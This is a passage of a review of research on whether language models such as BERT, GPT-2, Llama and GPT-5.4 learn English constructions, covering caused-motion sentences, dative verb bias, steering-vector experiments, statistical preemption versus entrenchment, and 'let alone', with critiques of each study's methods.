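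The high scores from layer 2 on are also easy to explain without appealing to meaning. Liu and Wu found their sentences by searching for sequences of parts of speech, so the resultative sentences have an adjective after the noun and the caused-motion sentences usually have a preposition. Many of the double-object sentences have a pronoun right after the verb. A probe can tell the groups apart by these features. The study included no control with random labels and no look-alikes, such as "I scramble them in the hot pan", which resembles a caused-motion sentence although the eggs stay in the pan.

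In plots of the vectors, the "way" sentences formed the tightest and most isolated group. Liu and Wu take this as evidence that the construction is highly schematic. But the construction requires the word "way" with a possessive before it, which makes it the least schematic of the four. The repeated word probably explains the tight group.

Finally, they measured how much attention each token received from the rest of the sentence. For each pair of patterns a and b, they calculated a ratio:

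(mean_a − mean_b)² / (variance_a + variance_b)

A high ratio means the amount of attention differs reliably between the two patterns. The ratio was highest for the object, particularly in layers 4 to 7, and next highest for the verb. The subject had a low ratio, although probes could identify the pattern from its vector. Liu and Wu conclude that BERT distinguishes the patterns mainly through the verb and its object. The measurements fit this conclusion but don't establish it, because nobody changed the attention to see whether BERT's predictions changed too.

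### Asking whether the object moves

A more direct approach is to test how a model interprets a sentence. According to *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, the translation program DeepL had trouble with the sentence about the sneezed foam in early 2023. Its German and Italian translations did not make clear that the foam left the cappuccino, while its Russian translation conveyed the movement but not that a sneeze caused it. These failures are only of historical interest, since they concern one sentence and a system that is now several years old.

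Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze (2025), in *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for the Caused-Motion Construction*, tested the pattern on 500 sentences. Such sentences are hard to collect. They are rare, and "I would take that into account" has the same grammatical structure although nothing moves. The researchers therefore combined software with human judgment:

1. A parser searched comments on Reddit for a verb followed by an object and a phrase with a preposition. On examples from Goldberg's work, this filter kept 97 percent of the real instances, but it also let through about three quarters of the false ones.
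2. The researchers gave priority to verbs that seldom take an object, since a verb like "throw" expresses motion by itself.
3. They tried 34 combinations of prompt and model to find a cheap and accurate way to filter the results further. The chosen set-up, with OpenAI's o3-mini, went through 9,046 sentences for about $3.60 and marked 598 as caused motion.
4. They checked these by hand and kept 292, or 49 percent. Another 208 came from sentences that they had labelled while developing the method.

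The collection includes "He hissed air through his clenched teeth" and "I just wept a single tear into my beard". The researchers included only sentences about physical movement, so they left out "We bounce ideas off each other".

The researchers asked a model whether the object in each sentence moves, then replaced the verb with "throw" and asked again. A model that answers "yes" both times passes. If it answers "no" to "People crane grand pianos to upper floors" but "yes" to "People throw grand pianos to upper floors", it has missed the motion that the pattern adds to "crane". If it answers "no" even with "throw", the researchers treat this as a general failure to understand the sentence or the question.

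An earlier version of the study, *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena* (2024), gives exact figures for older models on 765 sentences. The last column below, calculated from the others, shows how often each model was right about the original verb, excluding sentences where it failed even with "throw".

| Model | "Yes" both times | "Yes" only with "throw" | "No" with "throw" | Right about the original verb, if right about "throw" |
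|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70% | 12% | 18% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 8% | 23% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 11% | 32% | 84% |
| Gemini Pro | 43% | 13% | 44% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 11% | 46% | 80% |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | 6% | 57% | 87% |

The researchers stressed that even the best model had an error rate of over 30 percent. But most of the errors were on sentences with "throw", a verb that itself expresses motion, so they reveal little about the caused-motion pattern. Some of those answers may not have been errors. If someone might sneeze the foam off a cappuccino, "no" is a sensible answer to whether the foam is moving.

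To address this, the published study also rephrased the sentences as plain present-tense statements, and every model did better on them. It tested 13 models, most of them newer: GPT-4o-mini and 12 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered correctly about 90 percent of the time. The other models' results appear only in graphs, but most were clearly less accurate, and the Llama models improved with size. When the question also named the destination, as in "do pianos move to floors?", models gave fewer correct answers, mainly because they more often said "no" with "throw" as well.

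Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters did almost as well as the version with 27 billion. The researchers could not explain this, but it is possibly because the intended answer to every question was "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score, and Zhou and colleagues had already found models that answered "yes" to almost everything. Weissweiler and colleagues had labelled many sentences of the same shape in which nothing moves. Adding these to the test would show whether a model can distinguish them from sentences in which something does move.

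The way they collected the sentences also affected the results. While developing the filter, they found 36 real instances that it had missed, including "It rained arrows from the sky at any rate". All the models did much worse on these. Sentences that one language model misses are apparently difficult for others too, so a collection filtered by a model is easier than it should be. But the 36 sentences are probably harder than average, so they don't give a fair estimate either.

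### Pattern or words?

A model could work out that a sneeze moves the foam off a cappuccino without knowing the caused-motion pattern. Foam normally sits on a cappuccino, "off" suggests leaving a surface, and a sneeze can blow things about. Weissweiler and colleagues' labels show how much such clues matter. They count a dog that wheezes "himself to the floor" as moving, but not a person who wheezes "himself to death", although the verb and grammatical structure are the same. Likewise, they label "scramble it into the rice" as movement, but not "scramble them in the hot pan". People use these clues too, so a model isn't wrong to rely on them, but its correct answers don't show that it has attached a meaning to the pattern.

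The mistakes are more informative. In these cases, a model answers "no" when asked whether something moved, but "yes" when "throw" replaces the original verb. The nouns, the preposition and the pattern are the same in both sentences, so they were not enough for the model to infer motion without a verb that expresses it. In the 2024 version of the study, GPT-4 made this mistake most often with "steal", "eat", "tie", "smash" and "separate". The verbs it most often got right included "fling", "chuck" and "slam", which express motion by themselves. GPT-4 evidently depended on the verb in some sentences where a person could rely on the rest of the sentence.

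To isolate the pattern, an experimenter has to keep the words and change how they are arranged. Kaschak and Glenberg did this with people in 2000, as Johnson and Goldberg describe. Their participants read a story in which Lyn, a baseball player, grabs a crutch to prove that she can hit anything with anything. The story then ended in one of two ways:

- "Lyn crutched Tom her apple to prove her point"
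- "Lyn crutched her apple to prove her point to Tom"

The sentences differ only by one "to", and "crutch" is not an established verb of transfer. People were more likely to conclude that Tom got the apple when they read the double-object version. Li and colleagues achieved nearly this much control by using random words, but they measured distances between vectors rather than testing what a model concludes. Weissweiler and colleagues tested conclusions but left the helpful nouns and prepositions in place. Neither study gave a model a pair of sentences like Kaschak and Glenberg's and asked who received the object.

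## Verb bias: which verbs prefer which pattern

Verb bias is a verb's graded preference for one of two patterns that express roughly the same event. The best-studied case is the dative alternation, the choice between the double-object form ("gave him a book") and the prepositional form ("gave a book to him"). Many common verbs sound odd in the double-object form. For example, English speakers say "Ava said something to him" rather than "Ava said him something". Yet "Lyn crutched Tom her apple" works, even though "crutch" is hardly a verb of transfer.

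"Said him something" is odd, but neither the verb nor the pattern alone explains why. "Tell" is close in meaning to "say" and fits the double-object form, and "him something" is ordinary after "gave". To avoid "said him something", a model has to connect what it has learned about "say" with what it has learned about the double-object pattern.

### A scale instead of two classes

Linguists have usually divided these verbs into those that alternate between the two forms and those that don't, often following Beth Levin's 1993 catalogue. Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, compared this division with the judgments of 1,011 people. They took the 100 most frequent verbs from each class and wrote 25 sentence pairs for each, combining five recipients, from "him" to "a man from work", with five objects that suited the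 verb. Each participant saw 50 of the 5,000 pairs and moved a slider towards the version that sounded better, which produced 50,136 judgments in total.

Verbs that Levin classed as alternating got higher double-object ratings on average, but the two classes overlapped substantially, and the 200 verbs formed a continuous scale. People also rated the double-object form higher when the recipient was short and definite, and when the object was indefinite. These effects could outweigh the verb's, since supposedly non-alternating verbs with a pronoun recipient got higher double-object ratings than alternating verbs with a long, indefinite recipient.

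A slider encourages graded answers, so a smooth range of ratings doesn't prove that each speaker's grammar is graded. As Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, several yes-or-no factors could together produce the same result, as could differences between speakers.

To compare models with people, the researchers measured how much more probability each model assigned to the double-object version, averaged this over each verb's sentences, and compared the resulting ranking of verbs with the human ranking. GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimated a ceiling by repeatedly splitting the judgments into random halves. The two halves correlated at 0.95 on average, well above GPT-2 large's score.

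GPT-2 still did better than a recurrent network with over a billion parameters. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas GPT-2 can access any earlier word directly. GPT-2 could have done better because this design suits verb bias, or because it was trained on about ten times as much text. Hawkins and colleagues mention both explanations.

They also tested the models on 2,206 dative sentences from telephone conversations. They created the alternative version of each sentence and used the models' probabilities to guess which one the speaker had said. GPT-2 large was right 93.5 percent of the time. An earlier statistical model, which used 14 features that linguists labelled by hand, reached 92 percent, and a model of five-word sequences reached 80 percent. This is a weaker test of verb bias because the conversations contain only 37 of these verbs,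 and "give" accounts for 42 percent of the examples.

### Where the preference appears inside GPT-2

Hawkins and colleagues then used probes to find where the models store this information. They trained regressions to predict the human ratings from a model's activations at three points: after the verb, after the first phrase that follows it, and after the second.

Right after the verb, GPT-2's activations already predicted the ratings fairly well, and better than the recurrent networks' activations did. In all the models, the predictions improved after the next phrase, which usually reveals the pattern. In "Alice said him", for example, the pronoun reveals an unlikely combination of verb and pattern. By the end of the sentence, the models had lost some of this information.

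Immediately after the verb, the probe could detect the verb's preference even in the earliest layers of GPT-2 large, which suggests that the preference is part of the vector with which the model starts processing the verb. Later in the sentence, the probe could detect it only in the middle layers, where the model may already have combined the verb with its context. One would expect this if GPT-2 retrieves a fact about the verb and then integrates it with the pattern. But the probe's success doesn't show that the preference affects GPT-2's predictions.

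### Reversing the bias

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) uses structural priming, the tendency to repeat a recent sentence pattern, to test whether language models use verb bias. Someone who has just heard "The boy gave a ball to the girl" is slightly more likely to use the prepositional form next, and language models behave similarly. The verb in the earlier sentence affects the strength of the priming, so changing that verb's bias inside the model should change the priming.

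The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers strung together sentences that used the same verb in the same form, and recorded the model's activations at the verb of the last sentence. The average over ten such strings is called a steering vector. With 50 vectors for each form of 22 verbs, they had 2,200.
2. They added a vector to the activations at the verb of a new sentence that had no examples before it. They then measured the model's preference for the prepositional form, P(prepositional) / [P(prepositional) + P(double-object)].
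3. They calculated each verb's ordinary bias b from the same ratio, without any vector. A value near 1 means a strong preference for the prepositional form, and a value near 0 means a strong preference for the double-object form. After reducing the vectors to 50 dimensions, they fitted a regression that predicts b from a vector's position. Its coefficients, β, give the direction in which the predicted bias rises fastest.
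4. They moved each vector along this direction until the regression predicted a different bias.
5. They added the edited vectors to the model and measured its preference again.

The edit in step 4 is the smallest that produces the desired prediction. To change the prediction from η to η*, the vector moves by:

Δz = [(η* − η) / ‖β‖²] β

Suppose there are only two dimensions and β = (3, 4), so ‖β‖² is 25. Moving the vector by 5β/25 = (0.6, 0.8) raises the prediction by 5, because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Since b must stay between 0 and 1, the researchers did this calculation on a transformed scale. In the main results, they edited only the five most influential dimensions.

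Most of the reported figures are for Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model with 40 layers, but two Llama 3 models gave similar results. From layer 15 onwards, unedited vectors from prepositional examples made the model favour the prepositional form, and vectors from double-object examples had the opposite effect. Vectors from example verbs with a strong prepositional bias also produced a stronger preference for the prepositional form than vectors from verbs with a weak one.

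The researchers then flipped the bias, replacing b with 1 − b, so that 0.8 became 0.2. This reversed the relationship, so vectors from verbs with a strong prepositional bias now led to the lowest preference for the prepositional form. When they gave every verb the same extreme bias, the differences between verbs almost disappeared.

The edits changed the model's predictions in the expected direction and by graded amounts, which is good evidence that the model uses verb bias. But the results only concern how an example verb affects the next sentence. They don't show that an edit can make the model accept "said him something". The regression was also fitted to only 22 different values of b, one for each verb.

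### An error signal that the vectors contain but don't use

The steering vectors did not reproduce one feature of priming. A surprising example primes people more strongly than an expected one, so "Ava said him something" should prime the double-object form more than "Ava gave him something" does. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect, and many explain it as error-driven learning, in which a sentence changes a listener's expectations in proportion to how wrong they were. An earlier study by the same three researchers found the effect in language models that were given real example sentences.

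Zhou, McCoy and Frank expressed the error as e = b − s, where b is the verb's prepositional bias and s is 1 for a prepositional example and 0 for a double-object one. If a verb has a bias of 0.9, a double-object example gives an error of 0.9, which implies a large shift towards the double-object form. A prepositional example gives an error of −0.1, which implies a small shift towards the prepositional form.

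On this account, a double-object example should have the greatest effect when its verb normally prefers the prepositional form. Adding the unedited vectors had the reverse effect, because they passed on the verb's usual bias. But when the researchers found a direction for the error, e, and edited the vectors along it, the model's preferences shifted in roughly the way that error-driven learning predicts. The vectors therefore contain something like the error, and the model responds when researchers change it.

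The model may still use the error when it processes real examples, because the researchers took vectors only at the verb and the relevant signal may arise later in the sentence. They also warn that e largely reflects which form the example had, so the edits may partly have changed the form instead of the error.

Priming by real examples also affects the text that models write. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, asked seven open models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to complete openings such as "The student sent the". Without an example, the models rarely produced either dative form, and the prepositional form was more common. Examples of either form made that form more frequent. The double-object form increased more in relative terms, and the prepositional form more in absolute terms. Pucci and colleagues connect the relative increase with the inverse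 frequency effect, but the increase is weak evidence for that effect because a form that starts out rare needs few extra cases to double.

### Where the preferences come from

A model might learn to choose between the two forms by copying the datives in its training text, or it might apply a broader habit of English, such as putting short phrases before long ones. Most people prefer "She gave it to the boy who signed up for class" to "She gave the boy who signed up for class it", and the same habit appears in many sentences that aren't about giving.

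In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) separated the two sources by controlled rearing, which means training small models on edited versions of an 88-million-word text. They tested the models on 2,000 pairs of dative sentences. The last column of the table gives the effect of length. A negative number means a model favours the double-object form more when the recipient is shorter than the thing given, as English speakers do.

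| Training text | What it isolates | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | The usual preference, from all sources | −0.174 |
| Every dative in both forms | Whether the preference survives when the datives themselves show none | −0.081 |
| Every dative switched to its other form | Whether datives with the wrong order can overturn it | −0.012 (not significant) |
| No datives | Whether it arises from other sentences alone | −0.048 |
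| No verbs followed by two phrases | Whether it also arises without similar patterns, such as "sprayed the wall with paint" | −0.056 |
| The same, with short phrases moved first | The effect of a general short-first order | −0.064 |
| The same, in random order | The effect of having no general order | −0.017 (not significant) |
| The same, with long phrases moved first | The effect of a general long-first order | 0.010 (not significant) |
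| The same, with long phrases first and heads last | The effect of a long-first order in a language built more like Japanese | 0.055 |

Balancing the datives roughly halved the effect, so the models do learn from datives. But some of the effect remained, even though length made no difference in the balanced datives. Switching all the datives cancelled the preference but didn't reverse it. Something else in the training text must also have taught the models the usual preference, and results from models trained without datives confirm this.

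The reordered texts suggest that the models learn the short-first preference in datives from the general order of phrases in other sentences. When Yao and colleagues rearranged the phrases of every remaining sentence by length, the preference was strongest in the models trained on short-first text and reversed in those trained on long-first text with heads last. Poor learning of the reordered texts doesn't explain the pattern, because the long-first models predicted their own kind of text better than the random-order models did but still had a weaker short-first preference.

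Datives that the software missed may weaken the result. The researchers checked 4,000 sentences that the software had classed as non-dative and found one dative, so they estimated that about 2,250 remained in the full text. To compensate, they added the same number of datives in the wrong form. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but because it rests on a single dative, the true number could be several times higher. This problem affects the reordering experiment less, because all four of its texts contained the same sentences.

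These results explain the effect of length much better than they explain verb bias. The model trained on the unedited text did learn verb preferences, and its correlation with the human ratings across 155 verbs was 0.50, not far below the 0.59 of the smallest GPT-2, which had seen vastly more text. Yao and colleagues also found that the effect of living recipients depended on the verb. Living recipients went with the double-object form for "write" and "bring", as in "write me a letter", but with the prepositional form for "leave" and "sell". Models that had seen no datives showed much the same differences, so a verb's other uses must contain clues about its preferences. The researchers left identifying those clues to later work.

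### A new verb from one sentence

*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (Misra and Kim, 2024) provides more evidence that such clues exist. Misra and Kim trained models with only 8.4 million parameters on 4.2 million words of speech to American children. In this text, 26 verbs occurred in just one of the two dative forms. Linguists class 12 of these verbs, such as "deliver", as alternating and 14, such as "say", as non-alternating. The models gave the missing form higher scores for alternating verbs, as in "She delivered them the box", than for non-alternating verbs, as in "They said me hello". The models must have relied on something other than the frequency of the missing form, which was zero for all 26 verbs. The size of the difference is probably inflated, because Misra and Kim chose the model's design partly for its success on this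 test.

In the main experiment, Misra and Kim taught the models an invented verb, "pilked". They trained each model on one dative sentence containing the verb, with a short introduction, and updated only the vector for the new word. They then measured the probability the model assigned to "pilked" in the other dative form, using real sentences in which they had replaced the verb.

They varied the teaching sentence in 36,288 ways and scored each version. A sentence could earn up to four points for each of the two phrases after the verb, depending on how well the phrase matched the usual English arrangement. In the double-object form, the recipient is usually animate, already mentioned and expressed by a definite pronoun, while the thing given is usually inanimate, new and expressed by an indefinite full noun. Sentences also score higher when the shorter phrase comes first. "Laura pilked her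 a box with blocks", after an introduction that mentions the recipient, scores about 10.1. "Mark pilked a cup with water her", in which the cup receives a person, scores about −2.1.

The models extended "pilked" to the other form more readily after high-scoring sentences. This scoring method fitted the models' behaviour better than all 127 alternatives Misra and Kim tried. The phrase immediately after the verb mattered most. In double-object teaching sentences, the coefficient was 0.120 for the recipient and 0.037 for the thing given. In prepositional sentences, it was 0.154 for the thing given and 0.046 for the recipient.

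One way to understand this is to ask why a speaker would choose the form. In "Laura pilked her a box with blocks", the short, familiar "her" is reason enough to put the recipient first, so a learner can infer little about "pilk" from the word order. If a speaker uses an awkward order, the most likely reason is that the verb requires it, so a learner should hesitate to use the verb in the other form. Misra and Kim offer the result as a prediction about children, which has not yet been tested.

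Before making this prediction, they checked that the models reproduced some known findings about children. For example, children who learn a new verb in the double-object form readily use it in the prepositional form, but are more reluctant to do the reverse. The models appeared to show the same asymmetry. However, the test sentences differed between the two directions, so the asymmetry may partly reflect how probable those sentences were to begin with.

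### Learning what not to say

People can reject a sentence without having heard anyone call it wrong. Children sometimes say "Mom laughed the baby" to mean she made the baby laugh. Adults rarely correct such errors systematically, but children eventually stop making them. Linguists call the puzzle of how children learn this Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who described it in 1979. Never hearing a phrase isn't enough to rule it out, because most acceptable sentences never occur either.

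A count of zero also does not explain differences of degree. *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to estimate how often verbs take each dative form. It found no double-object uses for many of the 150 verbs it shared with the 2020 dataset, but the ratings in that dataset vary continuously.

Goldberg's answer is statistical preemption. Speakers learn to avoid a phrasing when they repeatedly hear another used where the first would have fitted. Someone who often hears "explain this to me" where "explain me this" would have meant the same thing concludes that "explain me this" is wrong. The same process could teach a child to say "went" instead of "goed".

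The rival explanation, entrenchment, is that the more often speakers hear a verb in its established uses, the less willing they are to accept it in a new one, whether or not the established uses could have replaced the new one. Hearing "He laughed" would then count against "Mom laughed the baby" as much as hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" does.

The verbs "cry" and "laugh" show how the explanations can differ. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) analyses children's conversations in which "cry" occurs 6,166 times as a verb, 49 of them in the "made him cry" pattern. "Laugh" occurs 1,781 times, 99 of them in that pattern. If nothing else mattered, entrenchment would predict that "cried the baby" sounds worse than "laughed the baby", because "cry" is the more frequent verb overall. Preemption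 would predict the opposite, because "laugh" occurs more often in the "made him" pattern.

Preemption and entrenchment are usually hard to separate, because every preempting use of a verb also adds to the verb's total frequency. Experiments on people have given mixed results. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2004 study by Anna Theakston in which adults and children found errors more acceptable with rare verbs than with common ones. Adults presumably know the right alternative for both kinds of verb, so this points to entrenchment. But when Samara and colleagues (2025) taught invented languages to adults and children, they found evidence for preemption and not for entrenchment.

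Passives were an early test case for language models. English speakers accept "The vacation lasted five days" but not "Five days was lasted by the vacation". Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, found that GPT-2's probabilities closely matched people's judgments of passives with various verbs. Verbs that were relatively rare in the passive tended to sound worse in it, which partly supports entrenchment. But some verbs sounded much worse than their frequency predicted, so the training text must contain other clues.

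A correlation can't show which clues a model learned from, so in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024), Leong and Linzen altered the training text to test two possible clues, a verb's meaning and the frequency of its different uses. Wang and colleagues point out that this work considers entrenchment as a whole and doesn't separate out the uses that could preempt a passive.

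### Do language models learn by preemption?

Wang and colleagues made that separation. They trained models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, and studied the verbs "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they removed all uses like "made me laugh" from one version of the text and the same number of other uses, such as "he laughed", from another, so that both versions contained the verb equally often. They then measured the surprisal of sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary".

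If "made me laugh" preempts "laughed me", removing it from the training data should make "Tommy laughed Mary" less surprising to a model. For most of the verbs, such sentences became more surprising instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treated the two patterns as related. English has verbs like "boil" that fit both, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". A model that learns this link may assign a higher probability to "laughed me" after training on "made me laugh".

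They looked for the same link during training. Just after a model processed a batch of text with one of the verbs in the "made me laugh" pattern, the surprisals of "Tommy made Mary laugh" and "Tommy laughed Mary" tended to rise or fall together. Preemption predicts they should move in opposite directions. But the two sentences share most of their words, so anything the model learned about "laugh" or "Mary" would also move both surprisals in the same direction.

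The results changed when the researchers removed all 7,452 uses of the "made me laugh" pattern, across every verb. Sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary" became slightly less surprising than when the researchers removed the same number of other uses. Removing the pattern only for intransitive verbs, such as "giggle" and "smile", had a similar effect in most cases. Evidence against "laughed me" may therefore accumulate across many verbs instead of verb by verb. Researchers have usually studied preemption one verb at a time, so Wang and colleagues propose testing whether it also works across verbs in people.

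The evidence on single verbs is limited. "Smile" had only 15 relevant uses and "sneeze" 31, so removing them was unlikely to have a large effect. In a repeat that kept ordinary word endings, the results for these two verbs switched to the direction that preemption predicts. The safest conclusion is that models of this size, trained on this text, show no clear preemption for individual verbs.

A possible reason is next-word training. Whenever "laugh" is followed by "at" or by the end of the sentence, training lowers the probability of "me" in that position. This happens after "made him laugh" as well as after "he laughed". To give "made him laugh" extra weight, the model would have to infer that the speaker could have said "laughed him" in the same situation. Wang and colleagues suggest that learners may need more information about the situation than the text provides.

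Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 14 models on 120 verbs, subtracting the surprisal of a verb's usual form from that of its unusual form. In LLaMA-2 7B, the differences correlated at 0.79 with the 2020 ratings. The difference averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with one dominant competing form and 0.91 for equally frequent verbs without one. When they trained GPT-2 further on the usual form of ten verbs, the difference grew by 0.73 bits.

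The comparison between verbs is partly circular. A verb's usual form is defined as its more frequent one, and verbs in the competing group take one form at least 60 percent of the time. For most verbs in the other group, no form exceeds 45 percent. Any model that tracks how often each verb takes each form would therefore show a larger difference in the competing group, whether or not one form blocks the other.

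Wang and colleagues also object to the measure. If the unusual form has a surprisal of 7 and the usual form 5, the difference is 2. More training on the usual form might lower its surprisal to 4, which raises the difference to 3 even though the unusual form is no less likely than before. When Wang and colleagues applied this measure to their own models, it suggested preemption for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze", but the surprisal of the unusual form did not. They add that GPT-2 had already learned its preferences before the extra training, so the experiment can't show how it first learned them.

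Another training result is odd, because tripling the unusual form reduced the difference by 0.29 bits, less than the 0.43 bits from making the two forms equally frequent. The paper also misreports the 2020 dataset as having 500 participants instead of 1,011, and attributes a 2015 study by Robenalt and Goldberg to "Winkler et al." For all these reasons, the paper's case for preemption deserves little weight, though its finding that models track verb preferences agrees with the earlier work.

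Bonial and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5.4, on adjectives such as "asleep". English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. Jeremy Boyd and Goldberg had shown in 2011 that people extend this restriction to invented adjectives. The table shows how often, in percent, the people in that study and two models put the adjective before the noun.

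| | "asleep" type | "sleeping" type | invented, like "asneld" | invented, like "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |

The models avoided the same phrases as people when the words were real, but made little distinction when the words were invented. GPT-5.4 had a slight preference in the wrong direction, but its 10-point difference amounts to only four of the 40 test items, so it may be chance. When asked directly, the models could almost always tell which invented adjectives belonged with "asleep", so they recognised the class but didn't apply its restriction.

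The study's subtitle says that models "do not preempt", which is more than the results show. An invented adjective has no history of use, so the test measures whether a restriction spreads to a new member of a class. The models may have learned to avoid "the asleep cat" through preemption, through entrenchment or by remembering which phrases occur. The comparison with people is also loose, because Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced their own sentences, whereas these models chose between two written ones.

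Bonial and colleagues ran a similar test on the dative alternation. They introduced invented verbs in four sentences that suggested either selling or transporting, and asked models which dative form sounded more natural. English transporting verbs, such as "push" and "pull", resist the double-object form. GPT-5.4 chose that form for 32.5 percent of the invented selling verbs and 20 percent of the transporting ones. GPT-4o-mini chose it for 35 and 12.5 percent, nearly as large a gap as it showed for real verbs. Most of the other models made little or no distinction. The researchers don't count this as preemption, since the meaning of a transporting verb may itself clash with the double-object form.

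## Whether models grasp the meaning of rare constructions

A model that prefers "said something to him" to "said him something" has learned something about English, but the preference doesn't show whether it grasps what either sentence means. To test this, researchers usually follow a construction with a statement that is true only if the construction means what linguists think it does. They then check whether the model assigns this statement a higher probability than one that contradicts the construction. Most of these tests have used "the X-er the Y-er" and "let alone".

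### Taller, therefore faster

*The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) tested three masked language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on the form and meaning of "the X-er the Y-er".

To test whether models recognise the form, they wrote a small grammar that generates look-alikes out of the same words. "The harder the two cats fight" can be half of a "the X-er the Y-er" sentence, but "The harder two fight the cats" can't, at least on any natural reading. They trained a probe on short sentences and tested it on sentences of all lengths made from different words. The probe could distinguish real instances from look-alikes from the third layer of each model onwards. With sentences from the web, where the look-alikes included "Subtract the smaller from the larger", accuracy was at least 80 percent from the middle layers on. Vocabulary accounts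 for some of that accuracy, since the look-alikes and instances from the web contained different words.

To test whether the models understood the meaning, the researchers gave them short texts with a gap. A text might read, "The taller you are, the faster you are. The shorter you are, the slower you are. Anna is taller than Ben. Therefore, Anna will be ___ than Ben." A model passes if it gives "faster" a higher probability than "slower". The second sentence doesn't affect the answer, but it ensures that both candidate words appear in the text.

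A model could choose the right word for a bad reason, so Weissweiler and colleagues also changed the opening sentences:

| Version | Opening sentences | Right word | Habit it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The taller you are, the faster you are. The shorter you are, the slower you are. | faster | |
| Reversed order | The shorter you are, the slower you are. The taller you are, the faster you are. | faster | repeating the most recent adjective |
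| Swapped adjectives | The taller you are, the slower you are. The shorter you are, the faster you are. | slower | favouring one adjective whatever the text says |

The larger version of BERT was right 37 percent of the time with the original order and 67 percent with the reversed order. It tended to repeat the last adjective in the text, and its average was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. For the smallest DeBERTa, swapping the adjectives turned right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse, in 99.7 percent of cases, so the model chose the same word almost regardless of the text. The figure for the other models was between 73 and 95 percent. A fourth version swapped the names, which made little difference.

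The researchers then tried to remove these habits by calibration, which means dividing the probability of each word by its average probability in texts that don't reveal the answer. Suppose a model gives "slower" a probability of 0.04 and "faster" 0.03, but their average probabilities in texts that don't reveal the answer are 0.04 and 0.02. The calibrated values are 1 and 1.5, so "faster" becomes the model's answer. The researchers made these texts by leaving out the opening sentences, putting new names in the last sentence, or replacing "taller" in "Anna is taller than Ben" with an unrelated adjective.

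The largest DeBERTa stayed between 49 and 55 percent with all three methods. The paper concludes that no model was clearly above chance, but the larger RoBERTa's scores don't fit this conclusion very well. It scored between 69 and 78 percent with the third method on all three versions in the table above, and between 52 and 75 percent with the other two methods, so it may have had a weak grasp of the construction.

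A low score is also hard to interpret, because the models had to apply a general rule to two particular people. The experiment did not include a version with an ordinary conditional, such as "If you are taller, you are faster". A model that also failed that version would have a problem with rules in general rather than with this construction in particular.

*Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar* (Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) gives two conflicting sets of results for DeBERTa. In one, the second-largest version performs at chance, and in the other, it scores 67 percent with the original order and 76 percent with the reversed order. The article also extends the test to OPT, a family of autoregressive models. This time a model had to choose between two endings, "Anna will be faster than Ben" and "Ben will be faster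 than Anna". The researchers excluded cases where a model preferred the same ending even after they swapped the names in the text. On the rest, all but one of the OPT models had nearly perfect accuracy.

However, the right ending always had the names in the same order as the sentence before it. The researchers therefore changed that sentence to "Anna is less tall than Ben", which makes "Ben will be faster than Anna" correct. This roughly inverted the results, so models that had almost always been right were now almost always wrong. They had apparently been copying the order of the names. The second test shows that the high scores on the first were not evidence of understanding. It doesn't rule out all understanding, though, because a model that understood the construction but overlooked "less" would make the same mistakes.

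### "Let alone" on 100 million words

*Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) studied "let alone" by training two human-scale models, using the design and scoring method that Misra and Mahowald had used for "a beautiful five days". "Let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times in the training text.

The tests of form used changes that are acceptable with "and" but not with "let alone". A model was right if the change lowered its score for the "let alone" sentence more than its score for the same sentence with "and".

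| Change | Result with "let alone" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Join two full clauses | I couldn't lift the blue box let alone I couldn't lift the red box | 88% |
| Move the phrase forward with "it is" | It is the blue box let alone the red box that I couldn't lift | 97% |
| Remove the negation | I could lift the blue box let alone the red box | 99% |

An item counted as correct only if the model was right with the colours in both orders, so Scivetti and colleagues put chance at 25 percent. As a check, they included two changes that "let alone" does allow, such as "let alone lift the red box". A model should show no consistent difference on these two changes, and accuracy was 31 and 38 percent.

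The test of meaning relied on "let alone" putting the more extreme item second. After "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", a model should favour "The green crate is heavier than the orange crate" over the reverse. If "and" replaces "let alone", the sentence supports neither follow-up over the other. The models were right on 4.9 percent of items, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4.1 when the researchers asked it directly.

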